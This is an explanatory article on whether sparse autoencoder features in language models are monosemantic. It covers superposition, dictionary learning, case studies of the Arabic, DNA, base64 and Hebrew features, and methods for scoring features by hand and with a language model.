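# Monosemanticity and overcomplete dictionaries: do sparse autoencoder features capture single concepts?

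## Polysemantic neurons, superposition and overcomplete dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity in terms a person can read. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by studying its parts. At each step, the larger network's activity is a long list of numbers, which the autoencoder rebuilds as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built such a dictionary and argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that most of its patterns stand for one concept each, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Researchers have since debated whether, and in what sense, that is right. To follow the debate, one needs to know why the network's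 neurons were hard to interpret.

### Neurons that mix concepts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, some of these layers consist of neurons and are called multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Bricken and colleagues studied a model that uses the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a neuron is either off or on to some degree. The outputs of all the neurons for one token make up the layer's activation. For a layer of 512 neurons, the activation is a list of 512 numbers, or equivalently a point in 512-dimensional space.

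A few neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one concept, but others are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied a small model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

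Polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret and to experiment on. When the first of these neurons activates, an observer learns only that the text is a citation, dialogue, a web request or Korean. The observer also can't isolate what the model does with Korean by removing the neuron, because that would remove whatever the neuron contributes to the other three.

### More directions than dimensions

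Individual neurons may be the wrong place to look for concepts. A neuron corresponds to one axis of the activation space, and nothing forces a network to line its concepts up with the axes. It could give a concept any direction, meaning any fixed pattern of strengths across many neurons. Some older evidence for this comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect such directions: the neurons of the next layer take weighted sums, so a neuron can pick up a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction. The idea that concepts are directions is still an assumption, and it does not cover every concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*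 (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, cites work that found days of the week and months arranged in circles, which take two dimensions rather than one.

If concepts merely lay at an angle to the neuron axes, rotating the axes would be enough to separate them. In a layer with two neurons, for example, two concepts could lie at right angles to each other but 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons would respond to both concepts and so look polysemantic, but a 45-degree rotation would give each concept its own axis. A dictionary with as many entries as the layer has neurons would then be sufficient.

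The superposition hypothesis is that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and that number grows exponentially with the dimension. Features stored along these directions interfere with one another. When one feature is on, anything that reads along a neighbouring direction also picks up a faint signal.

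Superposition can cause little error because most concepts are absent most of the time. Few tokens belong to a clause about music or a stretch of Korean, and two rare concepts seldom occur together. A small calculation from Shi and colleagues illustrates how much this helps. Suppose two concepts each occur independently with probability p, and a single number stores both: +1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. A ReLU applied to the number reads off the first concept, and a ReLU applied to its negative reads off the second. The scheme fails only when both concepts occur, with probability p², because +1 and −1 then cancel. The expected squared error, summed over the two concepts, is 2p². Storing the first concept faithfully and forgetting the second gives an error of p. If p is one in a hundred, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 with forgetting.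 Sharing works this well only with the ReLU, since the best linear readout leaves half the variance of each concept unexplained, however rare the concepts are.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn through ordinary training to represent more features than it has dimensions, without anyone designing the scheme. They generated data in which each input number stands for one feature and is zero with a chosen probability, then trained a small network to compress the inputs into a narrower layer and reconstruct them. In one version, five inputs of differing importance had to pass through two dimensions. When the inputs were usually nonzero, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each input was zero 80% of the time (80% sparsity), it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions.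 At 90% sparsity it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version of the network without the final ReLU never kept more inputs than it had dimensions.

Sparsity together with a nonlinearity can therefore produce superposition. It is less certain whether superposition explains the neuron that fires on both HTTP requests and Korean. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Mixed neurons may have other causes. For example, even in a layer with neurons to spare, random initial weights can leave several concepts on one neuron, and training may never separate them. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The cause matters when choosing a method, because classical methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. If superposition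 is the cause, the model has more true features, the hypothetical units that it uses, than any such method can return.

### Choosing among too many answers

A dictionary, or set of directions, is overcomplete when it has more directions than the space has dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, used overcomplete dictionaries to model cells in the mammalian visual cortex. They treated each image as a sum of overlapping elementary patterns and looked for patterns that would let each image be represented with only a few. Their method, sparse coding, balances reconstruction error against a penalty on activity, which is needed because an overcomplete dictionary can represent the same point in many ways.

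Three directions in a plane are enough to see the problem. Place them 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose the activation is the point (2, 0). It could be 2·d₁, or it could be 3·d₁ + d₂ + d₃, since d₂ and d₃ add up to (−1, 0) and cancel the extra unit of d₁. There are infinitely many such decompositions, because the three directions sum to zero and adding the same amount t of each doesn't move the point. The L1 penalty is the sum of the strengths, which is 2 for the first decomposition, 5 for the second, and 2 + 3t in general. The sum is smallest when t = 0, so a sparsity penalty selects 2·d₁.

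When strengths cannot go below zero, the rule amounts to lowering all three by the same amount until the smallest reaches zero. It therefore recovers the true strengths exactly whenever at least one of the three features was off. If the true strengths were 3, 1 and 1, the rule returns 2, 0 and 0, which is wrong for all three features. If all three features were on equally, the point is (0, 0), the same as if none were on, so no method can tell those two cases apart.

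Recovery is easier in high dimensions, and compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives the layer width needed. If at most k of d features are on at once and their directions are suitable (random ones usually are), the L1 rule recovers every feature's strength exactly from a layer whose width is on the order of k·log(d/k). The required width grows with the number of features on at once, but only slowly with the total number.

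These guarantees assume that the directions are known. An autoencoder must also learn the directions from activations alone, which makes a low penalty a less reliable guide. Suppose two true features are at right angles and often occur together, one unit of each. Representing them separately incurs a penalty of 2. If the dictionary has an entry pointing halfway between them, the penalty for the same point is √2, about 1.41. The penalty thus favours an entry for the pair, even where the model stores the two features separately. Bricken and colleagues raised a similar concern when they found hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics texts and another for "the" in mathematics. They thought the penalty might favour such combinations too strongly, though they also suspected that the model itself uses some of them to make more precise predictions.

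Before Anthropic, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, mixed a few at a time into artificial activations, and trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the result. To their mild surprise, its dictionary came close to the original directions, even when they made it up to eight times larger than the true set. But the weight on the penalty had to be about right. When it was too low, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations well but learned the wrong directions. Results on a real language model's activations looked different enough from the artificial ones that the researchers would not say whether they had found its features. Every test on a real model has this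 difficulty, because the true features are unknown and good reconstruction, though easy to measure, does not show that the autoencoder has found them.

### The sparse autoencoder

The version that Bricken and colleagues used has two steps. An encoder turns the activation into feature strengths, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an activation:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f + b

Here x is the layer's activation for one token, a list of 512 numbers. b is a learned baseline, also a list of 512 numbers, that the autoencoder subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding. E is the encoder's table of weights, with one row of 512 weights per feature, used to measure how well the activation matches that feature. The list c holds one adjustable number per feature, and when that number is negative, the feature turns on only if the match is good enough. The result, f, is the list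 of feature strengths, none below zero and most exactly zero. D is the decoder's table of weights, the dictionary itself, and its columns are the feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on. The rebuilt activation, x̂, is the baseline plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small on average over a very large sample of tokens:

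‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty from the plane example, where m is the number of features and λ is the penalty's weight. Each column of D must have length one. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling the length of every column and halving every strength.

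The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons, which gives it an expansion factor (the ratio of features to neurons) of 8. They also trained dictionaries with factors from 1 to 256, and they chose 8 more for convenience than as a measurement of how many features the layer has.

ReLU activations are never negative, so a dictionary could reconstruct them exactly by using 512 entries to copy the neurons and leaving the rest unused. This dictionary would be useless because its features would be the same polysemantic neurons. Only the penalty, which favors fewer and weaker feature activations, pushes training toward a different dictionary.

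Ideally, training would penalize the number of active features, the L0. But this count changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a slope to follow. The L1 has a slope, but it introduces a bias because it penalizes a feature's strength as well as its presence. In the plane example, with the point at (2, 0), the total loss is lowest when d₁ has a strength of 2 − λ/2 rather than 2, so the autoencoder finds the right feature but underestimates its strength.

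The encoder adds its own error. Finding the activations that best satisfy the L1 rule means solving a small optimisation problem for every token, and the encoder replaces this with one weighted sum and a ReLU. In the three-direction example, when d₁ and d₂ are each on with strength 1, the full L1 rule recovers 1, 1 and 0, but an encoder whose rows are the three directions returns 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Training can choose better rows, but in this plane no single set of rows is right for every pair. Bricken and colleagues accepted a weak method for two reasons. It can handle billions of activations, which they thought necessary for finding rare features. A stronger method might also find features that the model itself cannot access, whereas the encoder is built much like the model's own layers and should have about the same abilities. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) developed the same method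 in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

### Why sparse neurons were not enough

Training a model to have monosemantic neurons from the start would avoid the need to disentangle them afterwards. Bricken and colleagues tried this by pushing models towards fewer active neurons during training. The neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time, a constraint that rules out superposition.

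They explain the failure with a model that has one neuron, which can only be on or off. Four concepts, A, B, C and D, occur equally often and never together. Each concept determines the next token, so token A always follows concept A, and so on. The model's loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

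If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A with certainty when the neuron is on, and the loss is zero. The neuron is off three-quarters of the time, and the model can then only assign equal probability to B, C and D, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron instead fires on both A and B, two candidates remain whether it is on or off, so the loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition.

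The result in this example depends partly on the equal frequencies. If A made up half of the data and the other three shared the rest equally, the clean neuron would give the lower loss, about 0.55 against 0.61. An on-off neuron carries the most information when it fires about half the time. But few concepts are present on half of all tokens, and a neuron reserved for one that appears once in a thousand tokens does almost nothing to help predict the rest. Rarity therefore makes clean neurons an inefficient use of capacity, as well as keeping the interference from superposition low.

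The autoencoder avoids this problem because it is trained to reconstruct activations rather than predict tokens. Under squared error, a unit that combines two concepts has no such built-in advantage. Bricken and colleagues remark that superposition might otherwise continue "all the way down", leaving the dictionary as polysemantic as the layer it describes.

### Three claims about a feature

When training has gone well and the dictionary contains a feature that activates on Arabic script, people tend to say that the autoencoder has found the model's Arabic feature. That statement combines at least three claims that need different evidence.

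The most modest claim is that the feature has one meaning, so that when it is on, the text is in Arabic script. This property is called specificity, and one can check it by looking at the tokens on which the feature fires, including those where it fires weakly. Sensitivity is a separate property. A feature that missed half of all Arabic text would be a poor detector but could still be perfectly monosemantic.

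None of this shows that the model *uses* the feature. The autoencoder is given only activations, not what the rest of the model does with them, so it might pick up regularities of the training text that play no part in the computation. For example, Shi and colleagues describe a proof that a suitable layer of neurons with random weights makes every combination of the form "both A and B" readable from its activations, even though nothing downstream has learned to use these combinations. To show that the model uses a feature, one has to switch it off or turn it up and check that the model's predictions change in the way the feature's supposed meaning implies.

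The strongest claim is that a feature is one of the basic units from which the model builds its activations. A feature could respond to a single concept, and the model could depend on it, yet it could still be part of a larger unit or a combination of smaller ones, as with the feature for "the" in physics text. Better evidence would be finding the same feature again after retraining the autoencoder or enlarging its dictionary. The claim is also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and leaned towards calling a feature any property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues did not take a side on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They allowed that there may be no correct number of features,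 in which case dictionaries of different sizes would describe the same layer at different levels of detail.

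## Four features of the eight-fold dictionary tested one by one

Bricken and colleagues examined four of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary in detail. One responds to Arabic script, one to DNA sequences written as strings of A, C, G and T, one to Hebrew script, and one to base64, a format that represents binary data as text using 64 characters. For each feature they tried to establish five claims:

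1. When the feature is on, the text is usually of the kind in question (specificity).
2. When the text is of that kind, the feature is usually on (sensitivity).
3. The feature changes the model's output in a way that fits its supposed meaning.
4. No single neuron does the same job.
5. A dictionary trained on a second model contains a similar feature.

The second model differs from the first only in its random starting weights. Both have the same one-layer design and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection.

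### How the researchers scored the text

Checking specificity and sensitivity means knowing which tokens really are Arabic or DNA, and the sample ran to about 40 million tokens, far too many to read. For each concept, Bricken and colleagues therefore wrote a formula that scores text automatically, which they call a computational proxy:

log [ P(s | concept) / P(s) ]

Here s is a string ending at the token being scored. P(s | concept) is the probability of that string in text of the relevant kind, and P(s) is its probability in the training data overall. A positive score means the string is more likely in DNA, for example, than in the training data overall. Because a feature can respond to what came before a token, the researchers scored strings of different lengths ending at the same token and kept the highest score.

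The researchers estimated P(s) by multiplying together the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string. For DNA, they gave each of the four letters a probability of 1/4. For base64, they gave each permitted character a probability of 1/64 and any other character 10⁻¹⁰. These are crude models of text, and they can go wrong on short strings. The string "CAT" has a probability of 1/64 as DNA. If one token in 100,000 in the training data were "CAT", the ratio would be over 1,500, and a mention of a CAT scan would be mistaken for DNA. So for DNA the researchers scored only groups of two or more tokens.

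Arabic and Hebrew are easier because Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, gives each script its own blocks. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the formula equals P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic), which can be calculated without modeling Arabic spelling. The researchers set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string belongs to an Arabic block and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so with natural logarithms, a purely Arabic string scores about 6.6 and a string with one outside character scores about −16. The rule is strict because spaces, line breaks and full stops count as outside characters, even within an Arabic sentence.

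### When the Arabic feature fires

By this measure, 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires are in Arabic script. This share rises with activation strength, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the background rate, but three in four of the weakest activations still fall on tokens that the proxy doesn't classify as Arabic.

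*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives three possible reasons for this, only some of which would count against the feature. The proxy may be wrong, as when the feature fires on a line break inside an Arabic passage. The model may be wrong, because it is a weak one-layer model that often receives Arabic characters in pieces. If activation strength tracks how likely the text is to be Arabic, weak activations should sometimes occur on text that isn't. Or the autoencoder may be wrong. If the model uses more features than the dictionary can hold, the missing ones may show up as weak activations of features that mainly represent something else.

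That last possibility would be real polysemanticity, confined to weak activations. Bricken and colleagues did not measure how much each explanation contributes, but they found that the matching feature in the second model is more specific at activations between 0 and 1. Since they scored both features with the same proxy, errors in the proxy are probably not the whole explanation.

They also argued that the weak activations matter less. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, and when they weighted each activation by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic text. This is a good argument about what the feature contributes to the model's predictions. It gives less support to using the feature as a detector that treats every activation above zero as a sign of Arabic, because, as Bricken notes, most activations of most features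 are weak.

### When it fails to fire

The correlation between the Arabic feature's activation and its proxy is 0.74, which depends on both specificity and sensitivity. For two rare signals that are each either on or off, the correlation is close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.81 would imply a sensitivity of about 0.68. This estimate is rough because the feature's activation varies in strength, but it suggests that the feature misses a fair amount of Arabic.

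Where the main feature misses Arabic script, another feature tends to fire. In a random set of examples, the main feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits some characters, such as ث, into two tokens, neither of which is a complete character. The main feature typically fires only on the last token, while a different feature fires on the first.

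The dictionary as a whole covers Arabic better than its main Arabic feature does. But the label "Arabic script" is too broad for that feature, whose meaning is closer to "Arabic script, except the definite article and unfinished characters". The feature can still be monosemantic, but it doesn't match the concept a person would name after looking at its examples.

### What the Arabic feature does to the output

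A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, a feature has a fairly direct path to the logits. Bricken and colleagues multiplied the Arabic feature's direction by the weights between the neurons and the output, approximating a normalisation step. This gives one number per token for how far the feature raises or lowers that token's score. Most of the Arabic feature's numbers cluster around zero. A small separate group lies far above the rest and belongs to Arabic characters and the partial characters that begin them.

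These numbers could still overstate the feature's role. They might be too small to matter in practice, or the feature might only be on when other parts of the model have already made Arabic tokens very unlikely. To test this, the researchers removed the feature and observed what changed, a procedure called ablation. They ran the model on a passage as far as the neurons and used the encoder to compute the feature's strength f on each token. They then replaced the activation x with

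x − f·d

where d is the feature's direction, and let the model finish its predictions. Everything else in the activation stays as it was, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Without the feature, the model gave lower probabilities to the Arabic tokens that actually came next, and the drop was larger where the feature had been more active. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

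*Towards Monosemanticity* also reports the opposite of ablation, called clamping. The model received the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and continued the text with the Arabic feature held at its highest observed value. It wrote in Arabic script. Clamping the base64 feature likewise produced base64. Ablation tests a feature's role in ordinary text. Clamping is a more dramatic test but a less natural one, because the feature would never be strongly active in a list of numbers.

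These results are independent evidence because the autoencoder learned from the activations alone, so the model itself must be the reason its Arabic direction also promotes Arabic tokens. They do not show that the feature is one of the model's basic units. If the autoencoder had merged two smaller Arabic features from the model, ablating the merged feature would still hurt predictions of Arabic, and clamping it would probably still produce Arabic.

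Similar ablations work in much larger models. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten languages, including Arabic, in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each language, they looked for features whose average activation was much higher in that language than in the other nine. Ablating the top two raised the model's prediction error far more in the target language than in the others. This ablation is less selective than the one in the one-layer study because it removes everything along the feature's direction, even on tokens where the feature is off. In some layers, removing the top two French features together harmed French more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, which is expected if each can partly make up for the loss of the other. But the features were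 not always specific to one language. In six layers of the smaller Gemma model, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, ran the same kind of ablation on Llama 3.1 8B with features selected by a different method. Removing a language's features again raised the error substantially only in that language, but removing the English features made almost no difference. They suggest that English is so closely tied to the model's general concepts that it is spread over many features.

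In deep models, however, a feature's examples and output weights are a poorer guide to its effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Both fire on the word "green" in similar contexts and directly promote green-related tokens. When the researchers asked the model for the color of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second did not change it. Suppressing the second feature did, however, make the model give the hexadecimal code for blue when asked for the code for green. The two features act through different features in later layers. The one-layer model has no later layers, so it is the easiest setting in which to match a feature's meaning to its effects.

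### Neurons and the second model

Bricken and colleagues checked in several ways whether the autoencoder found a clean Arabic feature simply because the model has a clean Arabic neuron. Among the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons, Arabic script appeared just once. The feature's direction is also spread across many neurons. Twenty-seven have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude, whereas an even spread over all 512 would give each about 0.04. The three largest coefficients are negative, so the feature depends partly on those neurons being less active. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture. Someone studying the model one neuron at a time would have had little chance of noticing that it represents Arabic script.

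To find a counterpart in the second model, the researchers compared activations over about 41 million tokens. The best match in the second model's dictionary correlated at 0.91 with the original feature, and it too fires on Arabic script and promotes Arabic tokens. The two features' effects on the whole vocabulary correlate at only 0.23, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to interference. In both models the Arabic tokens stand out clearly, but the feature also pushes thousands of irrelevant tokens slightly up or down, in ways that differ between the models.

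The match makes it unlikely that the Arabic feature is an accident of one training run. But the two models share a design and a dataset, so this is one of the easiest tests of reproducibility, and a feature for something as distinctive as a script should pass it.

### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

Bricken and colleagues ran much the same tests on the other three features. The results for matching neurons and for the second model resemble those for the Arabic feature, but the correlations with the proxies vary widely.

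| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Correlation with its counterpart in the second model | Most similar neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Fires on many non-English languages |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | Fires on DNA only rarely |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | The same neuron as for Arabic |

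A low correlation between a feature and its proxy can come from a flaw in either one, and reading the cases where they disagree can show which. For the DNA feature, Bricken and colleagues drew random examples at several activation levels and found that the feature was indicating real DNA in all but two of the disagreements. The proxy had missed sequences such as "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", a standard way to begin writing a sequence. DNA should follow that punctuation, and ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting what came next, so "DNA comes next" may be a better description of the feature than "this is DNA". The feature also misses some DNA, and may stay off for the first few tokens of a sequence.

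The researchers attribute the low base64 figure of 0.38 mostly to the proxy, which they consider too broad. For example, it also picks out hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F. Suppose such a string has eight characters, split into four tokens that each make up one in 100,000 tokens of the data. Its estimated probability is 10⁻²⁰ as general text and 64⁻⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, as base64. The proxy compares base64 only with general text, not with other kinds of code, so it scores the string as base64 by a wide margin. The model has a separate feature for hexadecimal, so the base64 feature should not fire on the string. But part of the shortfall is due to the base64 feature itself, which doesn't fire on single digits within base64 strings because another feature handles them.

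The Hebrew feature falls short for similar reasons. Its proxy counts spaces and punctuation inside Hebrew text as non-Hebrew, and a second feature fires on the partial character that begins most Hebrew letters. The main feature also fires weakly on other languages with their own scripts, which looks more like a real lack of specificity.

These explanations are plausible, but they were mostly made after the fact. The proxy can't test a feature if researchers can blame every disagreement on the proxy. The explanation is best supported for DNA, where Bricken and colleagues examined a random sample of disagreements by hand. For base64, they named one cause but didn't estimate how much of the gap it explains.

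### Features chosen for ease of analysis

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that these four features were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". A proxy is possible because all four concepts can be defined in terms of characters. The researchers give text about fantasy games as an example of a concept that would be hard to capture in a simple formula. Even the boundaries of ordinary languages can be unclear. When Deng and colleagues placed a French noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish features became more active on that noun than they were when the noun stood alone. A formula based on characters could not settle whether the extra activity is a mistake.

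The selection probably biases the results in the dictionary's favor in a second way, because sharply defined concepts might also be easy for an autoencoder to isolate. Arabic letters, for example, look like nothing else in the data. The four features therefore show that at least some features in the dictionary are specific, influence the output as expected and are not copies of neurons. They can't show how common such features are, so the researchers then scored a random sample.

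Later work suggests that features for vaguer concepts are more likely to be specific than sensitive. In 2024, an update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread replaced the proxies with a language model that rated how relevant a concept was to each passage. The researchers tested three features of a much larger model, including one for brain science, and found that they usually did not activate on passages where the concept was clearly present. Not all features have this problem. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found that only 82 of 1,347 highly interpretable features missed half or more of the new texts written to resemble those that already activated them. This test is easier to pass, because it measures each feature against the kind of text that already activates it rather than against a concept named by a person.

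## The eight-fold dictionary scored as a whole

Bricken and colleagues scored a random sample of the dictionary's features, by hand and with a language model, and compared them with neurons scored the same way. They then measured how well the whole dictionary can replace the layer and how closely its features match those of the second model.

To build the dictionary, the researchers ran the one-layer transformer on 40 million passages, recorded the layer's activation on 250 tokens from each, and trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of the resulting 10 billion vectors. They never used a vector twice. In their experience, more data made the features look sharper.

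### Dead and ultra-rare features

Of the 4,096 features, 168 were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers excluded both groups from their analysis, which left 3,636 features, 89% of the dictionary, or about 7.1 per neuron.

Leaving these features out raises the scores, because the researchers could make sense of almost none of the ultra-rare ones. The exclusion is fair for judging whether the working features are monosemantic, since the ultra-rare ones seem to be a by-product of training the autoencoder. But to keep the excluded share down to 11%, the researchers had to intervene at four points early in training. Each time, they reset every feature that had not fired for 12,500 steps to point toward an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

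The waste can be much larger. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) repeated the study on an openly available one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. His dictionary was also eight-fold, with 16,384 features. None were dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he could not interpret them. That left about 6,550 features, or 3.2 per neuron, so the working dictionary was still overcomplete, but far less than eight-fold. His cutoff for rare features was a hundred times higher than the original study's, but the frequencies fell into two clusters, so the exact cutoff probably matters little. He thought the larger share of rare features might come from his simpler way of resetting inactive features, which gave them new random weights.

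The ultra-rare features' encoder rows, which determine when each feature fires, nearly all pointed the same way, but the features' decoder directions had little in common. On one input, 95% of the ultra-rare features fired together. When Nanda trained another autoencoder from a different random start, the same encoder direction appeared, and he guessed that it reflected something true about the transformer.

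In February 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team proposed a more mundane explanation. A feature that never learns a useful direction makes the reconstruction worse whenever it fires, so training pushes it to fire less. Training can do this by lowering the feature's adjustable number, c, or by using neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The autoencoder subtracts the baseline b before encoding, so each of these neurons gives the encoder nearly the same nonzero input on every token. A weight of the opposite sign turns that input into a steady negative contribution, which makes the feature fire less. All the failing features face the same pressure, so they learn the same weights. If this is right, there are no concepts hidden in the cluster, and a direction can appear in two training runs without representing anything.

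Cunningham and colleagues had similar trouble with the MLP layers of deeper models. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the features were active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. Their method worked better on the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, and most of their results come from there.

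### Scores from a human annotator

For the manual test, an annotator formed an interpretation of each feature or neuron from its examples and from the tokens it promotes, and then awarded points:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the annotator in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the promoted tokens fit it? | 0–3 |
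| If some promoted tokens do not fit, is there a clear gap in size between their effects and those of the tokens that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because the fourth question applies only when the answer to the third is less than perfect.

A polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic to someone who sees only its strongest examples. If a neuron fires at strength 9 on citations and 3 on Korean text, its top twenty examples would all be citations. To avoid this, Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals, sampled from all of them, and scored each interval separately against an interpretation meant to cover the whole range.

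The annotator, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, which means he had a confident, specific interpretation that also fit the promoted tokens. The median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form a hypothesis about it. The researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective.

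Jermyn was not told which units were features and which were neurons, but he had helped write both the paper and the rubric, and an expert might often guess. The study reports no second annotator, so we can't tell how closely two people would agree. These weaknesses could hardly produce a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale. They matter more for the features' score of 12, since a stricter annotator might have marked the same features lower. Nanda formed a similar impression without a rubric. Six of the first eight working features he examined seemed interpretable to him, though that is a tiny sample.

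The equal intervals also overrepresent strong firings, because most firings of most features are weak and fall into the lowest intervals, but every interval has the same chance of entering the sample. The median of 12 therefore describes the range of strengths rather than the typical firing. Weaker firings fit the interpretations less well, as with the Arabic feature. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a feature points at a slight angle to the direction the dictionary would ideally have learned. If a feature's direction is tilted 10 degrees from the ideal toward a perpendicular feature, it picks up about 17% of that feature's strength, which could appear as weak firing on the wrong text.

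### Scores from a language model

Because hand scoring is slow, the researchers also automated it, adapting a method for explaining neurons that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier in 2023. For each feature, they gave Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time, 49 short excerpts with the feature's activation marked on each token from 0 to 9. Ten excerpts came from the top of the feature's range, 24 from lower intervals and five from random text. The last ten contained the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly, but in other contexts. The researchers also gave Claude the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. Claude then wrote a brief description of the feature.

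In a new conversation, Claude then used the description to predict the feature's activations in 60 other excerpts of nine tokens each (540 tokens). The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 if Claude orders the tokens exactly right and about 0 if the description doesn't help. Twenty of the 60 excerpts again showed the feature's top tokens out of context, so that the description "the word *the*" could not score highly for a feature for "the" in machine learning texts.

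Features scored well above neurons. But features from a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights had an even higher median score, so the score is not sufficient evidence of monosemanticity.

It also depends on the mix of excerpts. Half of the 60 came from across the feature's activation range, whereas in ordinary text a feature typically fires on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. When the researchers reweighted the excerpts to match ordinary text, many features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. To see why, suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and its description fits all of those tokens but also 1% of the others. In a million tokens, the feature fires about 100 times, but the description fits about 10,100 tokens. By the approximation used earlier for the Arabic proxy, the correlation is √(100/10,100), or about 0.1.

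Bricken and colleagues did not adopt the reweighted score as their main measure, because it favors descriptions of what a feature does *not* fire on. The objection is reasonable, but the low scores still matter to anyone who wants to use the descriptions, because a description that can pick out a feature's examples in a balanced set may still fail to find where the feature fires in running text.

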